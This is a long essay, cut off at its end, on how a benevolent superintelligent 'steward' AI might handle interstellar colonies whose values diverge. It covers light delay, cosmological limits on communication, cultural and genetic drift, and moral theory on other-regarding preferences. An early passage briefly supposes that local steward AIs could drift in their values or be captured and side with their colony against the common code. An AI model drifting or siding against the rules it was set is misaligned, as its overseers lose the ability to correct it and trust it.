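# How an AI steward should treat distant human colonies whose values have come to conflict

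## The steward, the colonies and the delay between them

A steward is a superintelligent AI, one that outthinks people at every task, that humanity has entrusted with the care of human populations. While everybody lives around one star, the steward can learn of a quarrel and act on it within hours. Once people settle other stars, messages take years or centuries to arrive, and the settlers' descendants diverge in culture, biology and values, partly because they have so little contact with each other. Eventually two populations will want incompatible things, and the steward is supposed to serve both.

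Each settled system needs a steward on site, so each has a local steward, an instance of the steward that runs there and acts without waiting for orders. The people it looks after form a lineage, a population descended from one group of settlers, with its own later history, culture and biology. Local stewards can handle everyday care, but this doesn't settle who decides when lineages conflict. There are three candidate arrangements for making those decisions.

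- Under a single arbiter, one steward in one place rules on disputes for all lineages.
- In a federation of local stewards, each decides for itself except where a common code applies, a short list of rules that binds every lineage whatever its values.
- Under a partition, the lineages divide the stars, matter and energy among themselves, and each then governs its own share.

These can be mixed. A partition, for one, needs somebody to guard the boundaries.

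The problem assumes that the steward is competent and means well. This sets aside the most familiar worry about powerful AI, that its goals are bad, and leaves the question of what it means to serve people well when they want incompatible things. The assumption is a strong one to make over centuries, because a local steward's values, or its reading of its instructions, might shift little by little (steward drift). It might also come to side with the lineage it lives among against the common code (capture).

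The other assumption is that nothing outruns light.

### Where the question comes from

The British novelist and philosopher Olaf Stapledon raised an early version of the problem, without any AI, in a 1948 lecture to the British Interplanetary Society. He expected people to make other planets more habitable and to breed new human types suited to them. Each world would have its own kind of humanity, and Stapledon thought this variety was the best reason to settle other planets. He wanted the worlds to pool their experience in what he called a "commonwealth of worlds".

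Stapledon did not explain who would run his community of worlds. Crawford (2012), in *Stapledon's Interplanetary Man*, proposes a federation, because federal government best combines local autonomy with unity at the top, so the worlds can stay different without going to war. Crawford thinks this could work among the planets of one star, but finds it "far more doubtful" between stars because of the signal delay. Stapledon had less reason to worry about conflict, since he held that all sufficiently "awakened" beings would share one set of values and dismissed any other view as nonsense. Crawford replies that this is little more than an assertion, but accepts that descendants of one species, with a common biology and perhaps some common ethics, would find it easier to form a community than beings who evolved separately.

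The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this kind of authority a "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A friendly superintelligent machine could be a singleton if it were powerful enough. It would not have to meddle, and Bostrom describes one that people barely notice in daily life because it only maintains certain background conditions, such as security. He also allows for a singleton with no ruler, consisting of a moral code that enough agents accept and can enforce on one another.

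The single arbiter, if it could enforce its rulings, would be a machine singleton. A federation might be a singleton based on a moral code, though Bostrom requires the code to be prescriptive enough to coordinate a whole society, and a short list of prohibitions may not be. By his definition, a world government on Earth is not a singleton if there are independent space colonies within reach of Earth, but many singletons can coexist if they are too far apart to affect one another. Colonies a few dozen light-years apart fit neither case neatly, because they can affect one another but messages between them take decades.

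*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes putting an AI enforcer of a minimal code aboard every ship that leaves. Forethought argues that punishment after the fact fails. If an aggressor conquered a settled galaxy, the neighbours might need millions of years to find out and prepare a response, and each of them would rather strengthen its own defences than send a punitive expedition. Enforcement therefore has to be local and preventive. The enforcer has a much narrower job than a steward, since it only stops a few very serious harms and otherwise leaves people to govern themselves.

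### How long an answer takes

Light delay is the time a signal takes to travel between two systems. Across D light-years, a signal takes D years one way, and a question and its answer take 2D years. NASA's *What is a light-year?* gives distances of 4.25 light-years to Proxima Centauri, the nearest star beyond the Sun, and about 40 light-years to the seven-planet system TRAPPIST-1, and a width of about 100,000 light-years for the Milky Way. *A sub-2% Distance to M31* (Li, Riess and Yuan, 2021) puts Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, at 761 kiloparsecs, or about 2.48 million light-years. The margin of error is 11 kiloparsecs either way, which corresponds to about 36,000 years of one-way delay.

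| Between home and | One way | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Proxima Centauri | 4.25 years | 8.5 years |
| A colony at 12 light-years | 12 years | 24 years |
| A colony at 40 light-years | 40 years | 80 years |
| A point as far off as the Milky Way is wide | about 100,000 years | about 200,000 years |
| Andromeda | about 2.5 million years | about 5 million years |

Superintelligence does not change these figures. A steward can think faster at either end and guess well what the other end will say, but its guesses rely on information about people that is forty years out of date, and they could still be wrong. It can also send conditional instructions ("if they do this, do that"), which saves some back-and-forth, but somebody in the distant system must then judge whether the condition holds.

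Work on interstellar missions also reaches this conclusion. *Timing relationships and resulting communications challenges in relativistic travel* (2023) calculates when signals arrive aboard accelerating ships and concludes that two-way talk is very cumbersome except near the start or end of a voyage, and that crews must accept highly autonomous operation and give up on maintaining working or social ties with home. Because the delay comes from distance, this holds more or less regardless of the ship's speed. Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, a survey of the legal and physical limits on governing in space, is more cautious, writing that delay "may inevitably require some degree of autonomy" in decisions. Neither work considers an AI steward, but the argument applies whether a human or an AI is waiting for the reply.

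*Governments might prefer bringing resources back*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further and claims that no government in the Solar System could effectively govern colonies for long beyond the closest handful of stars, at most. It relies on an essay by Kevin Kohler for its argument. A footnote to Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* also cites Kohler, for the point that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. The one-way delay is 17 times as long to Proxima Centauri and 160 times as long to a colony 40 light-years away.

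Forethought concedes that nobody knows how quickly cohesion falls off as delay grows, so the three-month figure may not be reliable. The empires also relied on governors with their own ambitions, whereas local stewards would at least start with the same values. The historical record may therefore be too pessimistic a guide to how the stewards would behave. It is a better guide to the colonists, who would be human.

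Crawford comes at delay from the other side and compares it with how long the participants last. For cultures with lifetimes of hundreds of thousands or millions of years, he thinks, communities on the scale of the galaxy may still be possible, and perhaps even across the Local Group, the cluster of galaxies that contains the Milky Way and Andromeda. An eighty-year wait is a nuisance to a society that changes little in eighty years. To one that changes quickly, the answer arrives addressed to somebody else. (Crawford also notes that the speed of light as an absolute limit on communication is not known with confidence. He still treats it as the safest assumption.)

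### How many signals there can ever be

A steward that waits long enough will always get a reply from a colony within the galaxy, but over much larger distances a reply may never come. The expansion of the universe is speeding up, and it carries remote galaxies apart until light from one can no longer reach the other. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates how much conversation is possible before then. He imagines a civilisation that spreads from a home galaxy in all directions at a steady speed v, expressed as a fraction of the speed of light. His "degree of conversation", n, is the total number of signals that a newly founded colony and the home galaxy can ever send each other if they take turns and each waits for the other's signal to arrive.

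The derivation treats distance as a budget. Imagine a grid laid over space that stretches as space expands, so that two galaxies which merely drift apart with the expansion keep the same grid distance (cosmologists call it comoving distance). A flash of light that leaves today and travels for ever gets only so far on this grid, because the squares grow ever faster while it crosses them. With a(t) for the stretch of the grid at time t, today's value being 1, and with the speed of light set to 1, the total is

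$$R_{max} = \int_{t_0}^{\infty} \frac{dt}{a(t)} \approx 16.6 \text{ billion light-years.}$$

Olson calls the region inside that radius the "affectable universe", a term from Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), a study of how much of the universe anyone can observe or affect.

Everything that takes time now draws on the budget, and the price is the distance light could have covered meanwhile. A ship that travels a distance R at speed v takes as long as light would need for R/v, so founding the colony costs R/v. Each signal between colony and home costs R, and n of them cost nR. Let $R_n$ be the distance at which the voyage and exactly n signals use up the whole budget:

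$$\frac{R_n}{v} + nR_n = R_{max}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad R_n = \frac{vR_{max}}{1+vn}.$$

With n = 0 this gives $R_0 = vR_{max}$, the farthest a ship can ever get. $R_1$ is the greatest distance from which a new colony can still tell home that it exists, and $R_2$ the greatest distance at which it can also hear back. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so the share of the civilisation's final volume that lies within $R_n$ is

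$$\frac{V_n}{V_0} = \left(\frac{R_n}{R_0}\right)^3 = \frac{1}{(1+vn)^3}.$$

If a civilisation expands at half the speed of light, about 30% of its final volume can get a signal home, and only an eighth can ever receive a reply. The share that can signal home falls to one half when $(1+v)^3 = 2$, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light, or at about 0.26. As v approaches 1, seven eighths of the civilisation can never report back, and Olson compares settling that region to settling the inside of a black hole. Messages that leave home early enough do reach colonies there, but home can never answer anything they ask, so a steward could send them rules and never learn how the rules worked out.

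A clash of values would not necessarily stop the spread either. Olson points out that expansion continues if the settlers of each new galaxy find their own reason to settle the next, even if their goals have drifted far from the founders'.

For closer places, solving the same equation for n gives $n = R_{max}/R - 1/v$. For NGC 300, the nearest large galaxy outside the Local Group at about 6 million light-years, n is about 2,770. The ship's speed hardly matters at that distance, since even at a tenth of the speed of light the last term subtracts only 10. Because n counts questions and answers separately, this allows about 1,385 questions with answers. For the IC 342 group of galaxies, at 11 million light-years, n falls to about 1,510, and for the Perseus–Pisces supercluster, at 230 million, to around 70. These figures assume that the standard picture of cosmic acceleration is correct and that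 the expanding civilisation meets no others.

The expansion of the universe does not limit communication within a single galaxy, because gravity holds the galaxy together. Gravity also holds the Local Group together, so even the Milky Way and Andromeda could exchange messages indefinitely, at five million years per round trip. At this scale, a steward is constrained by deadlines. If something will happen in T years and two systems are D light-years apart, they can exchange T/D one-way signals beforehand, rounded down. That number can easily be zero for colonies at neighbouring stars with an urgent quarrel.

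### Near and Far

In a hypothetical case, two colonies, Near and Far, have grown out of settlements from the Solar System, which both still call home. Near is 12 light-years from home and Far is 40. They are 50 light-years from each other, so Near would wait a century for Far's answer to a question.

Near's people are long-lived, and their number grows by 0.1% a year. Far has short generations and grows by 1% a year. A century of waiting might be part of one lifetime in Near, but it is five generations in Far, at twenty years to a generation. Near's population doubles in about 690 years. Far's doubles in about 70, which is less time than home needs to send Far a question and get an answer. If the two populations started equal and Far had enough room, Far would outnumber Near by more than 7,000 to one after a thousand years. But Haqq-Misra argues that a population in space can be no larger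 than its life support allows, so net growth must eventually stop.

The first disagreement between Far and Near is about family life. Far raises its children in large groups and connects their brains directly so that they can share thoughts. Near raises children in small households over several decades and keeps every mind separate. Each finds the other's way repellent, but neither asks the other to change. Each has only a self-regarding preference, meaning a preference about how its own lineage lives.

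Far also creates minds that it designs to enjoy serving its people, and as far as anyone can tell, they do enjoy it. Near thinks this is a grave wrong and wants it stopped. The practice has no spillover, meaning it doesn't affect people in another system, and Near would know of it only through messages. Near's wish is an other-regarding preference, meaning a preference about how another lineage lives. The minds are also a party to the conflict, and neither colony represents them.

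Delay makes this dispute hard to handle from home. Suppose Far begins the practice in year 0. Home hears of it in year 40 and Near in year 50. If Near then asks home to step in, the request arrives in year 62 and a ruling reaches Far in year 102, by which time Far's population has nearly tripled. Even if home ruled on the day it heard the news, the ruling would not reach Far until year 80. Home could not back the ruling with force if space is defence dominant, meaning that holding a system takes far fewer resources than conquering it.

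In the last dispute, Near and Far both claim an unsettled star 30 light-years from each of them, and they cannot both own it. Far is running out of room. Near may never need the star, but it can foresee what a neighbour growing as fast as Far will do with it. Given the distances in this case, the star is between 18 and 27 light-years from the Solar System, closer than it is to either colony.

The speed of their ships determines how much the two colonies can say to each other before a fleet lands. At a fifth of the speed of light, which Olson notes engineers are already designing for, the voyage takes 150 years. If both fleets leave in the same year, each colony learns of the other's launch after 50 years, and they have time to exchange a question, an answer and one more message before the fleets arrive. Above three fifths of the speed of light, both fleets would reach the star before either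 colony knew that the other had sent one.

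## How separated populations diverge

Near and Far descend from people who lived around the same star, yet they now disagree about things as basic as how to raise a child. Some astronomers think that separated populations will nearly always grow apart. They first made this argument about alien visitors, whose absence people often explain by supposing that a whole species dislikes travel, say, or destroys itself. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, call this the "monocultural fallacy", because it takes an explanation that could fit one culture at one time and applies it to every culture of every species at all times.

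Treating a species spread across many stars as one culture is a form of the same mistake, they argue, for these reasons:

1. A shared culture comes from coordination and collective action.
2. Coordination gets harder when messages are slow, and when nobody is close enough to force anyone to go along.
3. It becomes impossible once light delay is a substantial part of a lifetime, or much longer than the time in which cultures change.
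4. Nothing outruns light, and the stars are far enough apart to cause delays of that length.

Wright and colleagues conclude that a species spread across interstellar space would be a "supercivilization", a large set of civilisations with distinct cultures that resemble each other only because they share an origin. They compare it to the first people who left Africa, whose tribes eventually covered more ground than anyone could walk in a lifetime. The interstellar equivalent is a "light-lifetime", the distance light travels in a lifetime, and no one could rule beyond it.

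Two populations can keep parts of their culture in common without coordination if both inherited them and neither has changed them. Coordination is needed only for the parts that would otherwise change, so the claim that a shared culture needs coordination is a little too strong. The argument gives a reason why nothing would bring the colonies back into line, but it doesn't explain what pushes them apart or how quickly.

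The claim about delay depends on how long people live. For people who live eighty years, a light-lifetime is 80 light-years, so a message between Near and Far, 50 light-years apart, arrives well within a lifetime. But a ruler also has to hear whether anyone obeyed. If the order and the report must both fit into one lifetime, the limit drops to 40 light-years, which is exactly how far Far is from home. If Near's people live a thousand years, they could in principle send a question 500 light-years and live to read the answer. Wright and colleagues offer the pace of cultural change as an alternative measure, which can give a different result. A colony whose customs turn over every thirty years is out of step with a correspondent 50 light-years away, however long its people live.

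Coercion also works differently once every system has a steward. As Wright and colleagues point out, European powers kept control of some of their colonies only by sending soldiers a long way at great expense. A local steward could enforce a common rule on the spot, but following the same rule doesn't give people the same culture.

Someone who lived eighty years at Proxima Centauri could send nine questions home, waiting for each answer before asking the next. Across the whole galaxy, almost no two colonies could exchange even one question and answer in that time. The argument for divergence is therefore very strong for a settled galaxy and weak for neighboring stars. Near and Far fall in between, and there the outcome depends on how fast languages, bodies and values change.

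### Language

Language is useful for estimating the rate of cultural change because it leaves dated records and changes whether or not anyone wants it to. *Language Development During Interstellar Travel* (McKenzie and Punske, 2020), a study of how the speech of a starship's crew and its descendants would change, reports that language has no constant rate of change like that of radioactive decay, which linguists in the 1950s had hoped to find. Historical cases do provide a range of rates.

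A new dialect can form in about three generations. English speakers from many regions moved to New Zealand in the mid-1800s, and their descendants shared a single new dialect within that time. A new language takes longer. Nearly all the vowels of English shifted between 1400 and 1600, and McKenzie and Punske think Shakespeare would have had to learn a different language to follow Chaucer read aloud. One of their reviewers objected that 200 years is not usually enough to make a language unintelligible, and they reply that a vowel shift impairs understanding more than most changes do. The Polynesians reached Hawaii and Easter Island in about 400–500 CE and New Zealand in about 1000, and their languages became mutually unintelligible even though many of the settlements kept up some exchange.

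A colony's population starts to diverge when its ship leaves. At a fifth of the speed of light, the voyage takes 60 years to Near and 200 years to Far, so the people who landed at Far would have been separated for as long as the English vowel shift took. McKenzie and Punske expect a voyage of several generations to produce its own dialect on board, and each later ship to bring another dialect.

Speech changes faster in small communities, because a new habit can quickly become the norm. Children also drive much of the change as they learn to talk. Far has five generations to a century, so its speech should change faster than that of Near, where the same adults remain for much longer. Adults change their speech too. The habit of ending statements on a rising tone spread through most of the English-speaking world in about forty years, and many people who had grown up without it adopted it.

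Near and Far could still read each other's messages if a steward translated them. Differences between their languages would therefore be better evidence of whether they still feel they belong together than of whether they can communicate. Speakers adjust their speech to match their own group, and they exaggerate a difference once it marks membership.

### Biology

Human bodies change far more slowly than speech, as long as nobody interferes. Part of the change is due to chance. Settlers carry only a sample of the gene variants that exist at home, and whatever they happen to carry becomes normal in the colony (the founder effect). Variants then become more or less common at random, because some people have many children and others have none (genetic drift). *Challenges for the human immune system after leaving Earth* lists both among the effects to expect in small settlements, along with bottlenecks,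 in which a catastrophe wipes out much of a population's genetic variety.

Drift has a simple formula. Suppose that N people breed in each generation and that all of them are equally likely to be parents. Everyone has two copies of each gene, so the population holds 2N copies. Pick any two copies in the children's generation. The chance that both came from the same copy in the parents' generation is 1/2N, and the chance that they didn't is 1 − 1/2N. Going back t generations, the chance that the two copies still have no common ancestor is that number multiplied by itself t times. What remains is F, the chance that they do have one:

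$$F = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{2N}\right)^t.$$

F is also the average share of the founders' genetic variety that drift has removed, where variety means the chance that two copies picked at random differ. Chance works separately in each colony, so Near and Far would lose different variants. With generations of twenty years, as in Far, the losses are:

| Breeding population | 5 generations (100 years) | 50 generations (1,000 years) | 400 generations (8,000 years) |
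|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 98% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 5% | 33% |
| 5,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% | 4% |

The table assumes a constant population, but Far's grows by 1% a year, or 22% per generation, so each generation loses less variety than the one before. However long the growth lasts, the total loss is only about 5.5 times 1/(2N), where N is the number of founders. For 500 founders that is about half a per cent, and by the time growth stopped, the population would be too large for drift to have much effect.

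Who founds the colony matters more. *Challenges for the human immune system* cites a simulation in which a Mars settlement needed at least 22 initial settlers to remain viable. The simulation tracked the colony's size for 28 years, about one generation, but 22 people would be a very poor sample of humanity's genes. If a variant accounts for 1% of the copies of a gene at home, a party of 22 has a 64% chance of not carrying it, while a party of 500 would almost certainly carry it.

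Mutation adds new variants slowly. *Evolutionary medicine and bioastronautics*, a paper on the mental health of astronauts, gives the human rate as about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ per letter of DNA per generation. At that rate, a line of descent would differ from its founder at about five letters in a million after 400 generations. Radiation could raise the rate, but even a tenfold increase would change only about five letters in a hundred thousand. The paper also argues that medicine and artificial living conditions would greatly weaken natural selection in space, allowing mildly harmful mutations to build up, although extreme conditions could still favour some variants over others.

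Where selection does act, it acts slowly. If each copy of a variant leaves 1% more descendants per generation than the alternative, the variant needs about 900 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%, or about 18,000 years in Far.

A lineage that edits its embryos could give every child born from next year the same genetic variant, and the whole population would have it within about one lifetime, once the older generations had died. *What Is Space Bioethics?* argues that modifying people to live off Earth could lead to "speciation-like divergence" in norms, identities and loyalties as well as in bodies. Far, for example, connects its children's brains, and somebody who grew up sharing thoughts may not see the point of privacy. *Technologized Reproduction in Space* adds that migration could become one-way, because people with the genes to survive elsewhere might be unable to come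 back. Neither claim has been tested, because nobody has yet grown up off Earth.

Genetic engineering could also keep separated populations alike, if they wanted that. A genome can be sent as data, so the home population could transmit the variants that a colony's founders didn't carry, and the signal would travel at the speed of light. How far bodies diverge would then depend mostly on people's choices, and so on their values.

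### Values

The best evidence on values comes from Earth, where countries are in constant contact. The World Values Survey has measured people's values in seven rounds since 1981. Seventy-six countries took part in at least two rounds, with 406,185 respondents in all, and 40 questions about values appeared in every round. Comparing each country's average answer to each question across rounds shows whether the averages have moved apart or closer together.

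National averages moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions, with the biggest changes on tolerance and obedience. Their standard deviation grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% on whether obedience is an important quality in a child. The share of people who named obedience fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

Trade, air travel and the internet did not prevent any of this, so contact alone doesn't stop values from diverging. The average effect was small, at about 0.004 per round on answers scaled from 0 to 1. The 33 countries with data for every decade had more distinctive values in the 2000s than in the 1990s, but there was no significant change between the 2000s and the 2010s. Countries in the same region grew more alike, even as the world as a whole diverged.

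The survey can't show how much faster values diverge without contact, because it includes no isolated countries for comparison. Isolation might even remove one cause of divergence. Some social scientists think countries emphasize certain values to set themselves apart from the West, and a colony that waits a century for its rival's reply has less to react against.

Societies can also move in the same direction and still differ. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies on 150 everyday norms, the unwritten rules about how to behave in particular situations. A shared trend towards permissiveness doesn't show whether the gaps between societies are closing.

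A colony founded by a small, like-minded group could differ in values from its home population from the start. Wright and colleagues note that small numbers of Europeans founded the overseas colonies, for a variety of social and political reasons, and the same may be true of settlers bound for another star. In the World Values Survey, the countries whose citizens agree most with one another tend to differ most from the rest of the world.

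The surveys cover only forty years, which is short compared with a thousand years of separation. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several reasons to expect much wider gaps later. People now agree about health, wealth and autonomy largely because these are useful for almost any goal. Once everybody has plenty of them, people will pursue what they want for its own sake, and they agree less about that. People also conform because dissenters lose allies and trading partners. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it, but Near can't put that kind of pressure on Far.

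New technology widens the range further. Forethought expects some people to stay basically human while others enhance their bodies or upload their minds and then redesign themselves, and different people may take advice from AI systems with different training and personalities. Crawford (2015), in *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation*, asks whether colonies that all began as liberal democracies would remain so, and leaves the question open. He also says a united colony might break up into many states, and the steward would then have to deal with more than one Far.

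Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who set off from the same spot are still close together after ten metres, whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. How fast the gap grows depends on the kind of walk. If each lineage keeps to its own straight line, the gap grows in proportion to time. If each one wanders, the gap grows more slowly. Suppose that a lineage's position on some question moves by a random amount every century, typically σ. After t centuries, the typical gap between two lineages is

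$$\sigma\sqrt{2t},$$

so it takes a hundred centuries to become ten times as wide as it was after one. Now suppose that something also pulls both lineages back towards a common point, and closes a small fraction k of the remaining distance every century. The gap then stops growing at about σ/√k. With a pull of only 1% a century, it levels off at ten times the typical move in one century. Real values won't follow so tidy a model, but it does show that even a weak pull matters a great deal over long periods, if there is one.

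### What could hold the lineages together

In the ancient world, couriers carried news of the new moon's sighting from Jerusalem to distant communities at walking pace. These communities "learned to live with approximation", according to The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy*. They could tolerate it because a lunar month has either 29 or 30 days, so a community that the courier hadn't reached might be a day off in its calendar, but it could see the next new moon for itself.

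Anything that each colony can check or calculate on the spot, such as a calendar, units of measurement or the wording of an old law, could stay the same in this way for as long as people care to keep it. New laws are harder to keep the same because they have to travel. By the time an amendment reaches Far, people there will have spent at least forty years interpreting the old text in their own way. According to The Space Review, habit, standards and memory will do more than commands from the centre to keep settlements in the outer Solar System aligned, even though the delays there are only hours.

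Broadcasts from home would reach everyone, but at different times. If both colonies copied home perfectly, Near would be 12 years behind and Far 40, so they would be 28 years of home's history apart. That is a small gap, but perfect copying is unlikely. People often prefer national or regional programmes even where they can freely watch foreign ones. National media haven't ended dialects either. McKenzie and Punske report that some dialects are merging into the standard while others grow more distinct, as a way for speakers to show who they are. They expect messages between Earth and a distant colony to settle into an old, fixed form of the language, much as the Catholic Church kept Latin. Broadcasts could therefore maintain a shared second language and stock of stories, with much less effect on colonists' everyday speech and habits.

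Identical AI teachers would have more influence, because they could talk with every child every day. Ordinary schools have had more success with written language than with speech. Everyone in Finland learns the standard language at school, but nobody speaks it as a native. Written French still has a past tense that dropped out of speech more than 200 years ago. AI teachers could probably do at least as well, and keep knowledge, a shared written language and the text of the common code the same everywhere, provided the teachers themselves don't drift.

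Whether these teachers could also keep values the same depends on how they teach. They would at least remove the divergence that comes from listening to different AI advisers. But if they help each child reason from that child's own starting point, the children of Near and Far could reach different conclusions. Steering every child towards the same answers would keep values the same for longer, though the history of schooling is a poor guide to how much longer, because no school has had teachers this capable.

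Morality may also be something that every population can discover for itself. Stapledon believed something close to this about "awakened" beings. Aeon's *How the discovery of extraterrestrial life would change morality* describes the philosophical version, in which moral facts don't depend on any culture or on human nature, and any suitably sophisticated agent would perceive them and be motivated by them. It calls this strong objectivism a minority position. If it is true, light delay doesn't matter, because the lineages would reach the same morality without communicating.

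Superintelligence might reduce moral disagreement. Forethought grants that much of this disagreement may come from disputes about facts or errors of reasoning, which AI advisers could clear up. The advisers could also let each person run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years of thought. But Forethought is sceptical that this would lead everyone to agree. People who start from different views and reflect in different ways could end up far apart without making any mistakes. Some might also not want to act on their conclusions.

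The past spread of liberal values is weak evidence that the values of distant colonies would converge. Forethought suggests that the spread may have been a single wave that could easily have gone another way, or that industrial economies favour such values, or that countries conform to trade and avoid war. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* separates agreement that people reach for rational reasons from agreement with other causes. Good arguments could persuade Near and Far independently, but trade and threats only work on people within reach. Agreement among countries on Earth is therefore evidence about distant colonies only to the extent that arguments produced it.

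Far would lack one of the pressures that changed earlier societies. Forethought observes that groups who suffered discrimination often won better treatment by protesting, striking and organising, but that designers could create digital minds that never complain and really enjoy serving. The minds Far creates are much like this, so they are unlikely to win Far over to Near's view by campaigning.

Convergence could also come too late, even if the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis concerns only where reflection ends, so two lineages could disagree for ten thousand years before reaching the same morality. And if morality permits raising children in both large groups and small households, Near and Far could agree on every moral truth and still raise their children differently.

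## When values are incompatible and when they only differ

If two colonies raise their children differently, a steward has nothing to resolve yet, because each can carry on as it likes. Values become incompatible when one colony can get what it wants only if another doesn't. A steward needs a way to recognise that situation, because many apparent clashes of values are problems that are easier to resolve.

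Call an arrangement feasible if the steward could bring it about with the technology and resources that exist. Let X be the set of feasible arrangements, N the set of arrangements that would satisfy Near, and F the set that would satisfy Far. What the two colonies want is incompatible if

$$X \cap N \cap F = \varnothing,$$

which means that no feasible arrangement satisfies both, even if both judge it with full information and somebody enforces it perfectly.

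The condition about enforcement excludes problems of trust. Suppose Near and Far claim the same star and would both accept an unarmed zone around it, but neither trusts the other to keep its warships away. Their aims are compatible, and they lack only a guarantee, which a steward might be able to provide.

The condition about information excludes disagreements about facts. Near might object to Far's servant minds because it suspects that they secretly suffer. If Far would also want to end the practice if they did, the colonies share the relevant value and disagree only about what the minds feel. Home can test for this by asking each colony what it would want if the minds suffer, if they feel nothing, and if they really enjoy their work. It should ask all three questions in one message, since a second round would take another 24 years with Near and another 80 with Far. Nobody may ever be sure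 what an artificial mind feels, but the steward would at least know what evidence could end the quarrel.

It is harder to decide what counts as satisfying a colony. Near might want a whole star but be content with a third of one. Nearly all values are incompatible if the sets N and F contain only each colony's favourite outcome, but very few are if the sets include every outcome the colony could tolerate. The steward also has to rely partly on what the colonies report, and a colony that expects to share has a reason to overstate the minimum it would accept.

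### Sorting the three disputes

The disagreement about child-rearing is a difference of custom. Each colony wants something only for its own children, so both are already satisfied with each doing as it pleases. If they lived in the same city, they might still quarrel over what the schools should teach, or over whether a child with a connected brain could sit an exam with children who think alone. These disputes don't arise at a distance of 50 light-years, though the colonies still find each other repellent. If Near's disgust turned into a wish that Far would stop, the disagreement would become a conflict even though Far had not changed.

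The unsettled star is a scarce good. Rivalry over it doesn't require different values, because two identical colonies would both want the star if both were running out of room. Its light and matter can be shared, however. With half the star instead of all of it, Far would run out of room only one doubling, or about 70 years, sooner.

Some versions of the dispute can't be settled by any division of the star. If Far wants room to grow for ever, even the whole star isn't enough. If each colony wants a bigger share than the other, they would disagree over any amount. Near might also want the star mainly to keep Far away from it. If Near fears an attack from there, it is worried about spillover, and a reliable guarantee could meet its concern. But if Near wants there to be fewer people like those in Far, no boundary would satisfy it.

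In the remaining dispute, over the servant minds, suppose both colonies agree on every fact, including that the minds are conscious, enjoy their work and would choose it again. Near still wants the practice to end and Far still wants it to continue, so no arrangement can fully satisfy both. Greater distance wouldn't help, because Near's preference is about what Far does, wherever Far is. Dividing up the stars wouldn't help either, since Far would go on making the minds in its own share. Limiting their number might be a compromise, but if Near objects to even one, a limit would leave both colonies dissatisfied.

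### Preferences about other people's lives

One response is that the steward shouldn't count Near's preference at all. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made the best-known case for this in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), where he distinguished personal preferences from external ones. BLTC Research's reference page *Preference* defines a personal preference as one about what I do or get, and an external preference as one about what other people do or get. If we replace individuals with lineages, these correspond closely to self-regarding and other-regarding preferences.

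Dworkin argued that counting external preferences amounts to counting some people twice. One of his examples is a town choosing between a swimming pool and a theatre. If 100 residents want to swim, 120 want to see plays, and another 50 will use neither but favour the pool because they admire athletes, the pool wins by 150 to 120. The swimmers have benefited from other people's approval as well as their own preferences, and the theatregoers have lost because fewer people admire them.

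"Double counting" isn't quite the right name for this, since each of the 270 residents had one vote and ignoring the 50 admirers means counting them zero times. Dworkin's other reason is better. BLTC Research describes it as a right to equal consideration and respect in the assignment of goods and opportunities, so what people get shouldn't depend on how highly their neighbours think of them.

The danger is greatest for small groups. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000), a defence of fairness in economic analysis, discusses a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A majority is so prejudiced against a minority that it finds "even the knowledge of its presence" very disagreeable. A steward that only maximised total satisfaction would remove the minority if the majority were large enough. The philosopher R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism by arguing that such cases are unrealistic,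 because real prejudice is never strong enough to outweigh the suffering of its victims. Chang replies that even weak prejudice can outweigh that suffering if the majority is large enough or the minority small enough.

Ordinary population growth could produce such a ratio between interstellar colonies. After a thousand years, for example, Far could outnumber Near by 7,000 to one. Suppose the people of Far then came to dislike the thought of minds being closed to one another. Even if each person in Near cared 5,000 times as much about keeping a private mind as each person in Far cared about ending the practice, adding up everyone's preferences would still favor Far.

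Excluding all other-regarding preferences would prevent that, but it would also exclude concern for victims. Someone in Boston in 1850 who wanted slavery in Georgia to end had a preference about how other people lived, as does anyone who wants to stop a stranger from beating a child.

Dworkin's rule can handle these cases if the victim also counts. The enslaved person has a personal preference not to be a slave, and that is reason enough to act, whatever anyone in Boston feels. The outsider's role is to point the victim out. The rule works less well for Far's servant minds, whose personal preferences favor Far. Near has to argue that Far wrongs the minds even though they like their lives, and perhaps because Far made them that way. Whether that would justify stopping Far depends on the limits of toleration.

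Even so, the steward can tell Near's concern from mere distaste, for example by asking whether the case for acting would weaken if half of Near stopped caring. If the complaint is that the practice upsets people in Near, the case would be half as strong. But a complaint that Far wrongs the minds is equally strong however many people make it, so the steward should then investigate the minds rather than how many people in Near object.

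People can present distaste as concern, sometimes without realising it. Far could say that Near's children are victims too, because they spend their lives alone in their own heads. The steward therefore can't rely on a colony's description of its own motives, and has to check whether there is a victim.

Chang would consider what a preference is for, and his liberal theory of welfare leaves out objectionable satisfactions, such as those of racist or malicious people. He borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen in which a poor person gains and a rich person loses, either because the government redistributes wealth or because it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. If the gains and losses of utility are the same in both cases, a theory based only on utility can't distinguish them. A rule against malicious preferences would exclude those of Williams's majority but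 not Near's wish, which isn't malicious, so the steward could still hear Near's complaint. However, the steward would have to judge which preferences are malicious, and Near and Far may not agree on that either.

### Sen's theorem

Counting other-regarding preferences causes a further problem. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved that two modest principles can contradict each other.

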